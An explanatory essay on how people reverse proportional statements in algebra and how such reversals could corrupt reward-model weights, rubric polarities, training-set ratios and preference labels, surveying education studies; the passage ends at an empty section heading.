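# Reversal and static-comparison errors when people turn stated preferences into reward specifications

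## The two errors and where they can enter a reward

The sentence "There are six times as many students as professors at this university" translates into the equation S = 6P, where S is the number of students and P is the number of professors. A common wrong answer is 6S = P. If there are ten professors, the correct equation gives sixty students, but the wrong one gives fewer than two.

Kim, Phang and colleagues, in *POETIC*, trace the problem to a letter that the education researchers Kaput and Clement sent to a journal in 1979. Thomas, in *A Process-Oriented Preference in the Writing of Algebraic Equations*, summarises the best-known early study, in which even calculus-level students made mistakes. Of the 150 tested, 37% gave a wrong equation, and two thirds of those wrote 6S = P.

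People who train and grade AI systems do a similar translation. They decide that one quality of an answer matters three times as much as another, or that one kind of mistake is five times as bad as another, and they turn that decision into numbers for a machine to use. It is easier to determine whether they could make the classroom mistake than whether they do.

A *reversal error* is a proportional relation written with its two quantities swapped, such as 6S = P instead of S = 6P. Lopez-Real (1995), in *How Important is the Reversal Error in Algebra?*, also recognises an additive kind, in which "s is 5 more than t" becomes s + 5 = t. Weights and ratios are multiplicative, so the proportional kind is the one relevant to rewards.

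The term "reversal error" describes the equation a person writes. Two explanations of why people write it go back to Clement, Lochhead and Monk, who published the student study in 1981. The first, *word-order matching*, means copying the order of the words in a sentence into the order of the symbols, which a person can do without picturing the situation the sentence describes. "Six times as many students" becomes 6S, "as" becomes the equals sign, and "professors" becomes P, giving 6S = P. Soneira, González-Calero and Arnau (2018), in *An assessment of the sources of the reversal error*, quote the original description, a "literal, direct mapping of the words of English into the symbols of algebra".

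*Static comparison* means reading an equation as a picture of matched groups rather than as a relation between numbers. The person imagines one professor with six students, writes 6S for the large group and P for the small one, and puts an equals sign between them to show that they belong together. The person understands the situation but uses S as a label for the students, like "kg" in a weight, instead of as the number of students.

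Rewording the problem can distinguish the two accounts. If the sentence is "the number of students is six times the number of professors", copying from left to right produces the correct equation, S = 6P, but someone who pictures matched groups may still write 6S = P. Researchers disagree about how much each account explains.

Static comparison can also mislead someone reading a correct equation. In a 1981 experiment by Rosnick, described by Soneira and colleagues, undergraduates saw S = 6P with the sentence it represents and had to choose what P stood for. More than 40% did not identify it as the number of professors. A reader who takes P to mean "a professor" may well read the equation as one student for six professors. When people write rewards, one person often writes down a relation and another turns it into code, so errors in reading the relation deserve as much attention as errors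 in writing it.

### The parts of a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each step or outcome. The *return* is the sum of those rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counted for less. For example, three rewards of 1, discounted by a tenth per step, give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training aims to maximize the return, so a mistake in the reward for a single step can count again at every step of the run.

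For many tasks, such as explaining a medical result, nobody can write the rule directly. One alternative is a *reward model*, a second model trained on human judgements to predict how good an output is. Its score serves as the reward. Another is a *rubric*, a list of written criteria, each worth a number of points, that a *grader* uses to score a response. The grader may be a person or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots). A criterion's *weight* is the number that determines how much it counts in the total.

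Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into rewards for training on medical and scientific questions. In the more explicit of their two methods, the grader gives each criterion a 1 if the response meets it and a 0 if not. The reward is then

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where the w's are the weights and the c's are the grader's ones and zeros. A language model labelled each criterion "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall", and the researchers assigned the labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An essential criterion therefore counts a little over three times as much as an optional one, which is a proportional claim of the same form as the one about students and professors.

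*Polarity* is whether meeting a criterion adds or subtracts points. In the weighted sum that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats as standard, a negative weight marks a behaviour to avoid. The formula divides this sum by the positive weights only, then clips the result to between 0 and 1.

### Four places where a reversal could enter

The derivations below use algebra to show how a reversed relation would change a reward. They do not measure how often people make this error.

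A reversal error can enter a reward most directly through the weights. The instruction "accuracy matters three times as much as brevity" means w_A = 3w_B, where w_A is the weight on accuracy and w_B is the weight on brevity. The reversed version is 3w_A = w_B. Only the ratio between the weights affects which of two answers ranks higher, so the intended version is equivalent to scoring answers by 3A + B and the reversed one to scoring them by A + 3B, where A and B are an answer's scores for accuracy and brevity. The reversed version can therefore rank a short but unreliable answer above an accurate but long-winded one when the intended version would rank them the other way.

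| Answer | Accuracy (A) | Brevity (B) | Intended score, 3A + B | Reversed score, A + 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

X scores 0.7 higher than the alternative under the intended weights and 1.1 lower under the reversed ones. A system in training would then receive more reward for the kind of answer its designers wanted less.

Reversing the weights does not flip the ranking of every pair. X leads by 0.4 on accuracy and trails by 0.5 on brevity, so X wins when w_A/w_B is greater than 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The intended ratio of 3 is above that threshold and the reversed ratio of 1/3 is below it. If Y had scored only 0.4 for brevity, the threshold would have been 0.25 and X would have won under both ratios. An answer that is better on both qualities wins under any positive weights, so a designer who tests a reward on one excellent answer and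 one terrible answer will see nothing wrong. The error can change the ranking only when the qualities conflict, because only then does the ranking depend on the weights.

A reversal causes a larger error when the stated ratio is larger. It replaces a ratio of k with 1/k, so the result is wrong by a factor of k squared. A threefold preference comes out nine times too weak, and a sixfold preference thirty-six times too weak.

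Proportions also determine how many examples of each kind go into a training set. Suppose a team building a reward model wants six times as many positive examples (good outputs) as negative ones, 700 in all. Then N_pos = 6N_neg, so 7N_neg = 700 and the set needs 600 positive and 100 negative examples. Solving the reversed equation, 6N_pos = N_neg, gives 100 positive and 600 negative. The total is still 700, so checking the size of the set would not reveal the reversal.

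How much harm this would do is less clear than with the weights, because it depends on the training method. A model that learns from its data how common good outputs are would expect one in seven to be good instead of six in seven. A method that corrects for the imbalance might lose little except variety in its positive examples. But the correction can also be applied backwards. With 600 positives and 100 negatives, the two groups have equal influence if each negative example counts six times as much as each positive one. If the positives get the sixfold weight by mistake, their combined influence is 3,600, against 100 for the negatives.

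A criterion can have the wrong sign even when no single factor is wrong. Most rubrics include some faults to avoid, and there are two consistent ways to handle them. The first is to describe the fault ("the response invents a source") and give it a negative weight. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) does this, giving negative weights only to criteria that describe violations. The second is to describe the absence of the fault ("the response invents no source") and give it a positive weight. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls this way, which is why theirs carry +0.9. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) also word a pitfall as something to avoid, so a 1 from the grader means the response avoided it.

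The two conventions are interchangeable. Let v be 1 when the fault is present and 0 when it is absent, and let m = 1 − v. Then

−w·v = −w(1 − m) = w·m − w.

The two sides reward the absence of the fault by the same amount, and the leftover −w is a constant that applies to every response. *MetaRubric* (2026) builds this conversion into its reward. All its weights are zero or positive, and a separate yes/no value for each criterion determines whether the original score is used as is or flipped. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) calls its criterion scores "polarity-aligned", a term that fits scores that all run in the same direction.

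A preference is reversed when someone takes the wording from one convention and the sign from the other. With a weight of −2 on "the response invents no source", an honest response loses two points and a dishonest one loses none. The designer wanted the honest response to score two points higher, but it scores two points lower. The two sample rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print contain one pitfall of each wording, both with a weight of −1, so no single convention scores both as intended.

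This is not strictly a reversal error, because nobody has swapped two quantities in a proportion. It resembles word-order matching in one respect, because a person could see that the phrase describes something bad and give it a minus without working out what happens when the grader returns a 1. That cause is a conjecture, and confusion between two house styles would produce the same rubric.

The remaining route is the direction of a pairwise label. Many reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a rater has marked the better one. Training raises the score of the marked response relative to the other, so swapping the mark reverses the effect. If a rater thinks "Y is worse than X" and has to fill in two fields, "preferred" and then "rejected", copying the names in order puts Y under "preferred". This would be a very literal form of word-order matching. Static comparison cannot occur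 here because there is no number to attach to either group.

Occasional swaps do limited harm. Say that raters favour X over Y with probability p, and that they swap any given label by accident with probability e. The data then show X as the winner with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

As long as e is below one half, the right answer still comes out ahead, but by a smaller margin. A consistent swap, such as when a programmer mixes up the two columns of a form, makes e = 1 and reverses the whole order.

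Reversed pairwise labels are also hard to find afterwards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the same rubric applies to both responses, criterion-by-criterion scores determine the pairwise label, but that the label does not reveal which criteria a response met. An auditor can use the criterion scores to recompute the comparison and see that a label is backwards, but cannot tell a reversed judgement from an unusual taste using the label alone.

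### Values, counts and labels

When someone says "accuracy matters three times as much as brevity," putting the 3 beside accuracy, the first thing named, is correct in the score 3A + B but wrong in the equation 3w_A = w_B. In the score, A is what an answer earned for accuracy, and 3 is the weight. In the equation, w_A is already the weight, so setting 3w_A equal to w_B makes the brevity weight three times the accuracy weight, which reverses the stated preference.

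So the format of the task probably matters a good deal. The habit can mislead people whenever they have to derive one weight from another or state a constraint between weights for an optimiser to satisfy, but it may never affect someone who types weights straight into a weighted sum.

Units of measurement show the same split. The mathematician Steven Strogatz used yards and feet as his example in a radio interview, KCUR's *Steven Strogatz* (2012). If a hallway is Y yards or F feet long, the correct equation is F = 3Y. It is tempting to write Y = 3F because a yard is three feet, but that would make a one-foot hallway three yards long. The statement "3 feet = 1 yard" is also true, even though it puts the 3 with feet instead of yards.

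Cook, Dawkins and Reed, in *Explicating interpretations of equivalence in measurement contexts*, explain how both can be right, using a lunar cycle of 28 days. "28 days = 1 lunar cycle" equates two magnitudes, the length of 28 days and the length of one cycle. In D = 28L, the letters are counts of days and cycles in the same stretch of time. That stretch equals D times the length of a day, and also L times the length of a cycle. Since a cycle is 28 times as long as a day, the stretch also equals 28L times the length of a day, so D = 28L. The factor changes sides because a bigger unit fits fewer times into the same stretch.

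Money works the same way. Madden (2012), in *Conversion Factors, and some speculations about student errors*, uses the exchange rate from a day in June 2011, when one euro bought 1.4315 dollars. If e and d are the *worth* of one euro and one dollar, then e = 1.4315d, but if E and D are the *numbers* of euros and dollars in a fair exchange, then D = 1.4315E.

A rubric writer might well include the rule "three minor errors are as bad as one serious error". Is "3M = S" a correct way to write it?

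| What M and S stand for | Correct relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values: the penalty for one error of each kind | 3M = S | 2 points and 6 points |
| Counts: the numbers of errors that do equal damage | M = 3S | 3 minor errors, 1 serious error |
| Labels: the names of the two kinds | none; "3M = S" is only shorthand | nothing to calculate |

One person can write an equation correctly and the next person can misread it. Suppose an expert writes 3M = S, where M and S are the penalties for a minor and a serious error, but a programmer reads M and S as the numbers of minor and serious errors that do equal damage. On that reading, three serious errors do as much harm as one minor error, so the programmer sets the penalties at 3 points for a minor error and 1 for a serious one. A response with two minor errors should lose 2 points and a response with one serious error should lose 3, but they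 now lose 6 and 1.

Everyday nouns make this kind of handover riskier. Madden observes that "raisins" can properly mean either the things in a bag of trail mix or the number of them. "Accuracy" is more ambiguous, since in a rubric it may mean the criterion, a response's score on it, or the criterion's weight.

The comparison with units also shows how rewards differ from the classroom problem. Students and professors are different kinds of things, so Cook and colleagues regard "28 students = 1 teacher" as a ratio that would be better written with a colon. It still works for scaling up, since multiplying both sides by 37 correctly gives 1,036 students for 37 teachers. Similarly, a team that thinks "six positives to one negative" and repeats that group a hundred times will build its set of 700 correctly without solving an equation. But penalties and weights are all measured in points, so they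 can always be read as values, and 3M = S is often a legitimate statement where 6S = P is not. This is one reason to be wary of applying classroom error rates directly to reward writing.

Static comparison may also be more likely in some reward rules than in others. Soneira and colleagues reason that it needs something a person can picture as separate items. Students fit that description, as do water and lemon juice if pictured in glasses, but density hardly does. By that reasoning, static comparison should be more common in a rule about minor and serious errors, which people count, than in one about accuracy and brevity, which they don't. This is a prediction from the theory, and the experiments behind the theory used algebra problems.

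Trying out numbers can help people catch the reversal error, but not reliably. Kim and colleagues interviewed ten engineering students and found that all those who made the error had treated the letter as a label for an object. When the interviewers suggested writing down test cases first, such as 6 students and 1 professor, every student produced correct ones, but most still got the equation wrong. The test cases led six students to notice a conflict with their equation and eventually correct the equation. Another student responded to the same conflict by first changing his test cases.

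## How often people reverse a proportional statement

A group at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst arrived at the students-and-professors question by simplifying a harder problem about ferry fares, according to Schoenfeld (1982) in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*. In the ferry problem, a boat carries L people, with one child for every two adults, and children pay half price. College students had to express the adult fare P in terms of L and the total fares collected, D. (The answer is P = 6D/(5L).) Fewer than 5% managed it, so the group tried easier and easier questions.

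One of these was the sentence about students and professors, with instructions to use S for the number of students and P for the number of professors. About a quarter of the 150 students whom Clement, Lochhead and Monk tested still reversed the relation. Soneira and colleagues (2018) describe them as engineering students, so they were hardly beginners.

The group's question about desserts was harder. For every four people at a restaurant who ordered cheesecake, five ordered strudel, and the students had to relate C, the number of cheesecakes, to S, the number of strudels. The sentence means that C/S = 4/5. Multiplying both sides by 5S gives

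5C = 4S.

Only 27% of the students wrote the correct equation, 5C = 4S, for a restaurant that sells four cheesecakes for every five strudels. With 40 cheesecakes and 50 strudels, both sides equal 200. The typical wrong answer was 4C = 5S, which describes a restaurant that sells five cheesecakes for every four strudels.

That answer is a smaller error than 6S = P, because it gets the ratio wrong by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 36. It is probably also harder to notice, because a restaurant could easily sell a little more cheesecake than strudel, whereas a university with ten professors and fewer than two students is absurd. If the same holds for rewards, reversing two nearly equal weights would be the least harmful kind of reversal and the hardest to notice.

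Students also made the mistake when they started from an equation or a picture. In one question they had to put A = 7S into English, where A is the number of assemblers in a factory and S is the number of solderers. Only 29% wrote a correct sentence, and the usual error was "seven solderers for every assembler". In another question they saw a drawing of a sample of a factory's output, eight red planes and five blue ones, and had to write an equation relating the numbers of red and blue planes. Only 32% wrote 5R = 8B or an equivalent.

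Schoenfeld says that more than four fifths of the wrong answers to these four questions were reversals. This is compatible with the lower figure of two thirds for the students-and-professors question alone. If equal numbers of people tried each question, reversals must have made up at least 82% of the errors on the other three.

The same students averaged more than 95% correct on six control questions, so weak arithmetic does not explain these results. One control question asked how many men a school has if it has 50 women and eight times as many men as women. The students could use a proportion to find a number, but many could not write it down as an equation. One interviewee, who was earning a B+ in calculus and could differentiate quickly with the chain rule, solved none of the four translation questions.

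The group also tested 17 professional engineers, each with 10 to 30 years of experience, on the first day of a programming course. The engineers had to write an equation for the statement that, at a football game, for every four people who bought sandwiches, five bought hamburgers. Only nine wrote a correct equation, although all 17 succeeded with a similar ratio when they wrote a program instead. The engineers are probably more like people who write reward functions than anyone else in these experiments. But with a group this small, the true success rate for such engineers could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, and the eight wrong answers may not all have been reversals.

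### Rates in other groups

Later researchers found the error elsewhere, at rates that varied considerably. Wollman (1983), in *Determining the Sources of Error in a Translation from Sentence to Equation*, ran six studies and concluded that at least one college student in three is likely to reverse a sentence of the form "there are n times as many x as y". Cooper (1986), in *Exhibition of the mathematical 'reversal error' by final-year secondary-teacher trainees*, had trainees translate sentences into equations and equations into sentences. A substantial proportion reversed the relation in each task, and the error was more common among trainees in some subjects than in others. Cooper adds that high school teachers and university staff also make the error.

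For *The Students–Professors Problem*, Jankvist and Niss gave 296 upper-secondary students in Denmark a version that went from the situation to the mathematics, and 658 students a version that went from the mathematics to the situation. Students again made reversal errors, but they also made types of error that earlier studies had not reported. An audit that checks only for swapped quantities could therefore miss other mistranslations of the same sentence.

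Thomas gave several wordings to the same people, 75 Year 9 pupils at a selective school and 128 undergraduates training to teach children aged 4 to 12. When the statement was "m is 5 times n", 8% of the pupils and 10% of the trainees reversed it. When one record was "three times as long as" another, 13% of the pupils and 23% of the trainees did. The last question, in which a band makes four times as many singles as albums, most resembled the students-and-professors problem. 43% of the pupils and 40% of the trainees reversed that relation, and all of the pupils' wrong answers were reversals.

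Lopez-Real found a similar gap among 577 secondary pupils in Hong Kong, although different pupils answered each version. With "s is 4 times t", 11% reversed the relation. With "10 times as many students as teachers", 32% of those who went straight to the equation reversed it. Wording seems to change the rate by a factor of three or more. By analogy, a designer who thinks "the accuracy weight is three times the brevity weight" may be less likely to reverse the relation than one who thinks "accuracy matters three times as much as brevity", but neither experiment involved weights.

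*Insights into the reversal error* (Soneira, Bansilal and Govender, 2021) reports the largest difference between populations. It compared 79 South African and 211 Spanish trainee primary teachers in the second year of their degrees. Each trainee translated 12 everyday statements into equations by dragging names, numbers and operators into place on a screen, and could change each equation before submitting it. In six of the statements, copying the word order would produce a reversal. The Spanish trainees reversed 39% of these and the South Africans 10%. On the other six, where copying the word order gives the right equation, the reversal rates were 34% and 4%.

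| Group | Statement | Reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 calculus-level students | six times as many students as professors | about 25% | Clement, Lochhead and Monk |
| College students | n times as many x as y | at least 33% | Wollman |
| 75 Year 9 pupils | four times as many singles as albums | 43% | Thomas |
| 128 trainee teachers | four times as many singles as albums | 40% | Thomas |
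| 194 Hong Kong pupils | 10 times as many students as teachers | 32% | Lopez-Real |
| 211 Spanish trainee teachers | six statements where word order misleads | 39% | Soneira and colleagues (2021) |
| 79 South African trainee teachers | six statements where word order misleads | 10% | Soneira and colleagues (2021) |

The Spanish and South African figures are averages over six statements, while the others are shares of people who reversed a single one.

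Privilege is an unlikely explanation for the low South African rate. Two thirds of that group had attended schools that charge no fees, whose pupils generally do worse in mathematics, and 95% spoke English as a second language. About a fifth of their answers had errors other than reversal, such as adding the number instead of multiplying by it, compared with about 1% of the Spanish answers. On the six statements with misleading word order, reversals made up 97% of the Spanish errors but a third of the South African ones.

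Soneira and colleagues suggest that curriculum and teaching may account for the difference. Language could also be involved, because the South Africans read the classic item in its usual English wording, while the Spanish version translates literally as "it is six times greater the community of students than that of professors". Both groups were also convenience samples. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that 25% or 40% holds for a new population.

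In the same study, reversal rates varied more among the Spanish trainees than chance would explain. If every Spanish trainee had been equally likely to reverse any of the six misleading statements, the spread of their individual rates (measured by the standard deviation) would have been about 0.20. It was 0.36. On the other six statements it was 0.40, where chance alone would give 0.19. Some trainees must therefore have made the error repeatedly while others seldom or never did. Among the South Africans, the spread was close to what chance would produce, at 0.15 against 0.12 for the misleading statements and 0.09 against 0.08 for the rest.

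The Spanish reversals look like a habit, and the South African ones more like occasional slips. The difference would matter for catching the error by review, because someone who has made a slip has a fair chance of spotting it on a second reading, while someone who habitually reverses would probably approve the same equation again.

### Test conditions, haste and checking

The tests are strong evidence that many educated people get proportional equations wrong in one particular direction. In most of these groups, the wrong answers are concentrated in one form, whereas random carelessness would spread them over many. The South African trainees are the clear exception.

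It is much less certain how often the same people would make the error at work, because most of the subjects were pupils or students translating short, isolated statements. Lopez-Real acknowledges that anonymous pupils have no stake in the outcome of such tests and may write the first thing that comes to mind. The questions often give them no chance to reflect or adjust, and Lopez-Real doubts that many professional mathematics educators would want to be judged on their own first attempts. The equation also serves no purpose, since anyone who wants to know how many students go with seven teachers can work it out from the sentence.

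Reward designers probably reverse proportional statements less often than the people in these experiments, though perhaps not much less often. Designers use the relation in a larger calculation, a colleague may read it, and they eventually see how a system trained on it behaves. But that behaviour depends on many other choices, so a disappointing result may not lead them back to one reversed ratio. None of the people in these experiments wrote a reward, so the size of the difference is a guess.

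There is better evidence that the error depends on how people approach the task. Wollman lists haste, not thinking to check the equation, and not basing the equation on meaning among the main sources of the error. This is mildly encouraging, because a working procedure can change the first two.

In Lopez-Real's Hong Kong test, pupils reversed the relation less often when they answered easier questions before writing the equation. Some first worked out how many students there would be with 7 teachers, then with N teachers, and then wrote an equation relating N teachers to M students. Others began with N. Across these two versions, 14% of 383 pupils reversed the relation and 69% wrote a correct equation, compared with 32% and 50% of the 194 pupils who had no lead-up questions.

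The same thing happened when the pupils worked from a table of meat prices instead of a sentence. Reversals fell from 26% to 9%.

Lopez-Real suggests that the extra questions slow pupils down and make them think about what the statement means. As evidence of this, 13% of the correct equations from pupils who had lead-up questions for the students-and-teachers statement took an unusual form, such as M/N = 10. If those pupils had copied their previous answer, 10N, they would have written M = 10N. The explanation is plausible, but the extra questions also gave pupils most of the equation, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

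Working out a number first did not help in itself. Of the pupils who began with 7 teachers, 17% reversed the equation, compared with 10% of those who began with N. Lopez-Real found this difference hard to explain. Yet 97% of the pupils asked about 7 teachers answered that question correctly, so most of those who reversed the equation must first have worked out that 7 teachers go with 70 students. Substituting these numbers into their equation, 10M = N, would have given 700 = 7.

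## Experiments on why people reverse the relation

Clement had 25 students solve problems similar to the Hong Kong pupils' aloud. *La coincidencia del orden de las palabras como un modelo explicativo* (Laserna-Belenguer, Arnau and González-Calero, 2014) reports that the interviews suggested deep-seated conceptual difficulties rather than carelessness. Carelessness alone may therefore not explain why the Hong Kong pupils reversed an equation when they knew the right numbers.

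The correct equation is hard to write partly because it does not describe the scene. No university with P professors contains a group of 6P professors. To write S = 6P, a person has to imagine multiplying the professors until there is one for every student, and then equate that imaginary number with the real number of students. Clement called this step the "hypothetical active operation". Ventura-Campos, Ferrando-Esteve and Epifanio (2022), in *The underlying neural bases of the reversal error*, treat both of Clement's accounts as ways of skipping it. In word-order matching the person never pictures the scene, while in static comparison the person pictures it and writes it down unchanged.

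If copying causes the error, the right rewording should remove nearly all of it. If the picture causes it, rewording should have little effect, and the error should depend more on whether the letters look like labels and whether the things compared are easy to picture in groups.

### Rewording the sentence

MacGregor and Stacey published the best-known challenge to word-order matching in 1993. They used sentences whose literal translation is correct, and students still reversed the relation. They also examined the form of the answers to statements such as "z is equal to the sum of 3 and y", which translates literally to z = 3 + y. Thomas (1994) lists three of the answers to that statement, none of which keeps its order: 3 + y = z (66 students), y + 3 = z (9 students), and 3y = z (36 students).

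MacGregor and Stacey inferred that students first build a mental model of the relation and then write the equation from that model. They proposed that in the models that lead to reversals, the number is associated with the larger variable. This extends static comparison to sentences like "y is 8 times z", where the letters can't be labels for students or professors. None of the three answers is a reversal, since two are correct and the third turns a sum into a product. The counts are therefore better evidence against literal copying in general than for any one cause of reversals.

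Lopez-Real compared two ways of wording the same relation, neither with a misleading word order. Of 191 pupils, 21 reversed "s is 4 times t", but none of the 194 who saw "4 times t is the same as s" did. With addition, 21 of 191 reversed "p is 6 more than q", but only 3 of 194 reversed "6 more than q is the same as p".

Neither account predicts this. All four sentences can be copied directly into correct equations, so someone who only copies should get all of them right, and someone working from a picture should do equally well or badly on both versions. Lopez-Real suggests that people read in chunks. A pupil may read "s is 4 times" as a complete thought, meaning that s becomes four times bigger, and then write 4s.

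Other researchers have compared sentences whose word order misleads with sentences whose word order gives the right equation. The figures below are reversal rates. The Chinese figures come from *Strategy Profiles in Solving Algebra Word Problems* by Mo, Jiang and Li (2026), who ran the first of the two Chinese tests and cite the second.

| Group | Task | Word order misleads | Word order helps |
|---|---|---|---|
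| 211 Spanish trainee teachers | build the equation on a screen | 39% | 34% |
| 79 South African trainee teachers | build the equation on a screen | 10% | 4% |
| Chinese eighth graders | choose between two equations | 78% | 16% |
| Other Chinese eighth graders | write the equation | 37% | 11% |

Word-order matching does not easily explain the Spanish figures from the 2018 study by Soneira and colleagues. The effect of word order was statistically significant but only 5 percentage points, and the trainees reversed about a third of the relations even when copying the word order would have given the right answer. Soneira and colleagues kept the grammar of their sentences as uniform as they could, so the 5-point effect is probably the fairest estimate of the influence of word order alone in that population.

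The gap in the Chinese study is far larger but harder to interpret. Mo and colleagues showed 213 students, from seventh grade to university, sentences that were each paired with two equations, one correct and one reversed. Seventh and eighth graders chose the reversed equation for almost 80% of the misleading sentences, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 31% among eleventh graders and 27% among science and engineering students.

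Mo and colleagues attribute these errors to copying, but their results are only weak evidence for that explanation, though good evidence that wording matters. Their misleading sentences had the form "there are n X for every m Y", which describes matched groups, so static comparison predicts the same errors. Their helpful sentences had the form "the number of X times n is m times the number of Y", which is close to reading the equation aloud. They set static comparison aside without testing it, partly because in their preliminary work Chinese students did equally well whether the variables were initials or x and y.

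A study of bilingual trainee teachers gives clearer evidence for word-order matching. In *The role of language on the reversal error*, González-Calero, Berciano and Arnau (2020) tested 169 people who spoke both Basque and Spanish. Basque orders the quantities in such a comparison so that copying from left to right cannot produce a reversal. Ventura-Campos and colleagues report that reversals were significantly less common when the statements were in Basque. Static comparison does not obviously explain this, since the statements describe the same situation in either language.

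Static comparison also does not easily explain the results of a 2015 experiment in which González-Calero, Arnau and Laserna-Belenguer gave 214 undergraduates comparisons in Spanish. The students made fewer reversals with "n times less than" than with "n times more than", even though "five times more patients than doctors" and "five times fewer doctors than patients" call up the same picture, one doctor beside five patients. Reversal rates also did not differ significantly between additive and multiplicative comparisons. A picture of matched groups should cause reversals mainly in multiplicative comparisons, because "six more men than women" does not give the number of men to put beside each woman.

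Word-order matching can explain the "times less" result if people multiply whenever they see "times", an assumption the experiment did not test. Copying "five times fewer doctors than patients" into a product gives 5D = P, which is correct. Copying it into a quotient gives D/5 = P, which is a reversal. People who multiply would therefore often get the right equation by accident.

### The order of symbols in the wrong equations

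Laserna-Belenguer and colleagues looked instead at how people wrote the reversed equations. They gave eight Spanish statements to 172 trainee teachers, who produced 495 reversals. There are eight simple ways to write a reversal, including 6S = P, P = S × 6 and S = P/6. Only seven of the 495 used division, which supports the assumption about "times".

For seven of the eight statements, the most common reversed equation kept the order of the sentence. The position of the number also followed the wording. "There are six times more students than professors" puts the number before the larger quantity, while "a snake is ten times as long as a worm" puts it after. When the trainees wrote a reversed product with the larger quantity on the left, they put the number first in 155 of 200 equations for the four statements like the first example, but in only 54 of 125 for the four like the second.

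So the sentence affected how people wrote the equation. But only 226 of the 495 reversals kept the sentence's exact order, and 163 began with the quantity that the sentence names last, as in P = 6S. A person copying from left to right would have to swap the two sides afterwards to write that.

Wording also affected the error rate in the same data. The trainees reversed 27% of the "times more than" statements and 45% of the "times as many as" statements, although both phrases put the quantities in the same order. "Times more than" is the usual expression in Spanish, so unfamiliarity with the other phrase may account for some of the difference.

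### Labels and pictures

Boudreaux, Kanim and White Brahmia (2015), in *Student facility with ratio and proportion*, interviewed a mathematics major who first wrote 6S = P and later changed it to S = 6P. She explained the first equation by saying that "one professor is worth six students", which treats the equals sign as a rate of exchange. The correct equation, S = 6P, bothered her more because she thought that if its two sides were equal, the university must have as many professors as students.

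Her explanation closely matches the standard description of static comparison. But she gave it after writing the equation, and someone who had only copied the sentence's word order might give the same explanation if asked.

In *Addressing the Reversal Error with a Visualization Tool*, Kenney, An and colleagues asked Nicole, an engineering student, to write an equation for a country that exports twelve times as much oil as coal. Explaining her reasoning as she worked, she said that one coal goes with 12 oil, and typed C = 12O. Copying the order of the words would have given 12O = C, so she was not following it. She then tested C = 12 and O = 1, which fit her equation but contradict the sentence. She noticed the mistake only when the program drew boxes for her numbers and there were too many for coal.

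Nicole's test failed because she took the numbers from her equation instead of from the problem. A reward designer could make the same mistake by checking a weight against examples calculated from that weight.

The result hardest to explain by word-order matching comes from an experiment that used a picture. *Modeling Abstract Numeric Relations Using Concrete Notations* (Landy, Brookes and Smout, 2011) describes work by Mestre and Lochhead with college students in Israel, the United States and Japan. When an aerial photograph of five cows and one pig replaced the sentence about students and teachers, reversal rates stayed the same or went up, even though the students had no word order to copy.

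If people reverse the relation because they read letters as labels, clearer names should help. Soneira and colleagues tested this on 241 Spanish trainees, who built equations from buttons. Half had buttons with names like "professors", and half had names like "number of professors". The reversal rates were 28% and 27%, respectively. Using Nₛ and Nₚ instead of S and P did not help in an earlier test either. Cooper reduced reversals by putting a multiplication sign between the number and the letter, according to Ventura-Campos and colleagues, but replacing the initials with letters such as x made no difference. The sign may help because "6·S" looks less like "six students" than "6S" does.

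These failures are evidence against renaming the variables as a remedy. They are weaker evidence against static comparison as an explanation, because a person can read "number of professors" and still think about professors, as Soneira and colleagues point out.

The 2018 study also contains the best support for static comparison. The 211 Spanish trainees reversed 41% of statements about things people can count, 36% of those about quantities like volume, and 33% of those about quantities like density, which is the order static comparison predicts. All three differences were statistically significant but small, and the trainees still reversed a third of the statements about quantities like density, which are the hardest to picture. The South African trainees' reversals varied only with word order, so static comparison may not occur in every population.

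### Products, quotients and objects on a scale

The form of the equation changes the error rate a good deal. Fisher, Borchert and Bassok (2011) had people write the relation as a division, which for the students and professors would be S/6 = P. Landy and colleagues report that in one of these studies, 29% of the multiplication equations were reversals, compared with 8% of the division equations. Fisher and colleagues reason that people treat multiplication as the standard form and can copy a sentence straight into a product but not into a quotient, so having to divide makes them think.

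Landy and colleagues offer a third account, which they call *concrete alignment*. They propose that people do try to model the situation, but also try to keep words that are together in the sentence together in the equation. "Six times as many students" ties the 6 to the students. In a correct product, S = 6P, the 6 moves to the professors, whereas in a correct quotient, S/6 = P, it stays with the students. Static comparison is also compatible with the result, because a person who always attaches the number to the larger group will be wrong with a product and right with a quotient.

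Landy and colleagues had 16 undergraduates write equations about two sets of objects on a balanced scale, to distinguish their account from copying. Suppose there are five rhinos for every six elephants. If R and E are the numbers of animals, the correct equation is 6R = 5E. If they are the weights of one rhino and one elephant, it is 5R = 6E. The sentence is the same in both cases, but the order of its numbers and animals matches only the second equation.

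Students reversed 76% of the relations when the layouts conflicted and 13% when they matched. The pattern was weaker when the students had to write quotients, but it persisted. If division simply blocks copying, it should have disappeared. The sample was tiny, and Landy and colleagues admit that a run of hard problems may have discouraged the students from thinking each one through, so 76% is a poor guide to how often people make the error elsewhere.

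Two further experiments suggest that people follow the order of a text even while thinking about its meaning. In one, 95 undergraduates wrote equations for easy additive comparisons and got 90% right. They followed the order of the sentence more often when it led to the correct answer, which would be unlikely if they were following it without thinking. In the other, physics students recalled Newton's law of gravitation and applied it to a story about asteroids. The two masses can go in either order in the formula, and 24 of 27 students wrote them in the order they appeared in the story.

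### Practice and time pressure

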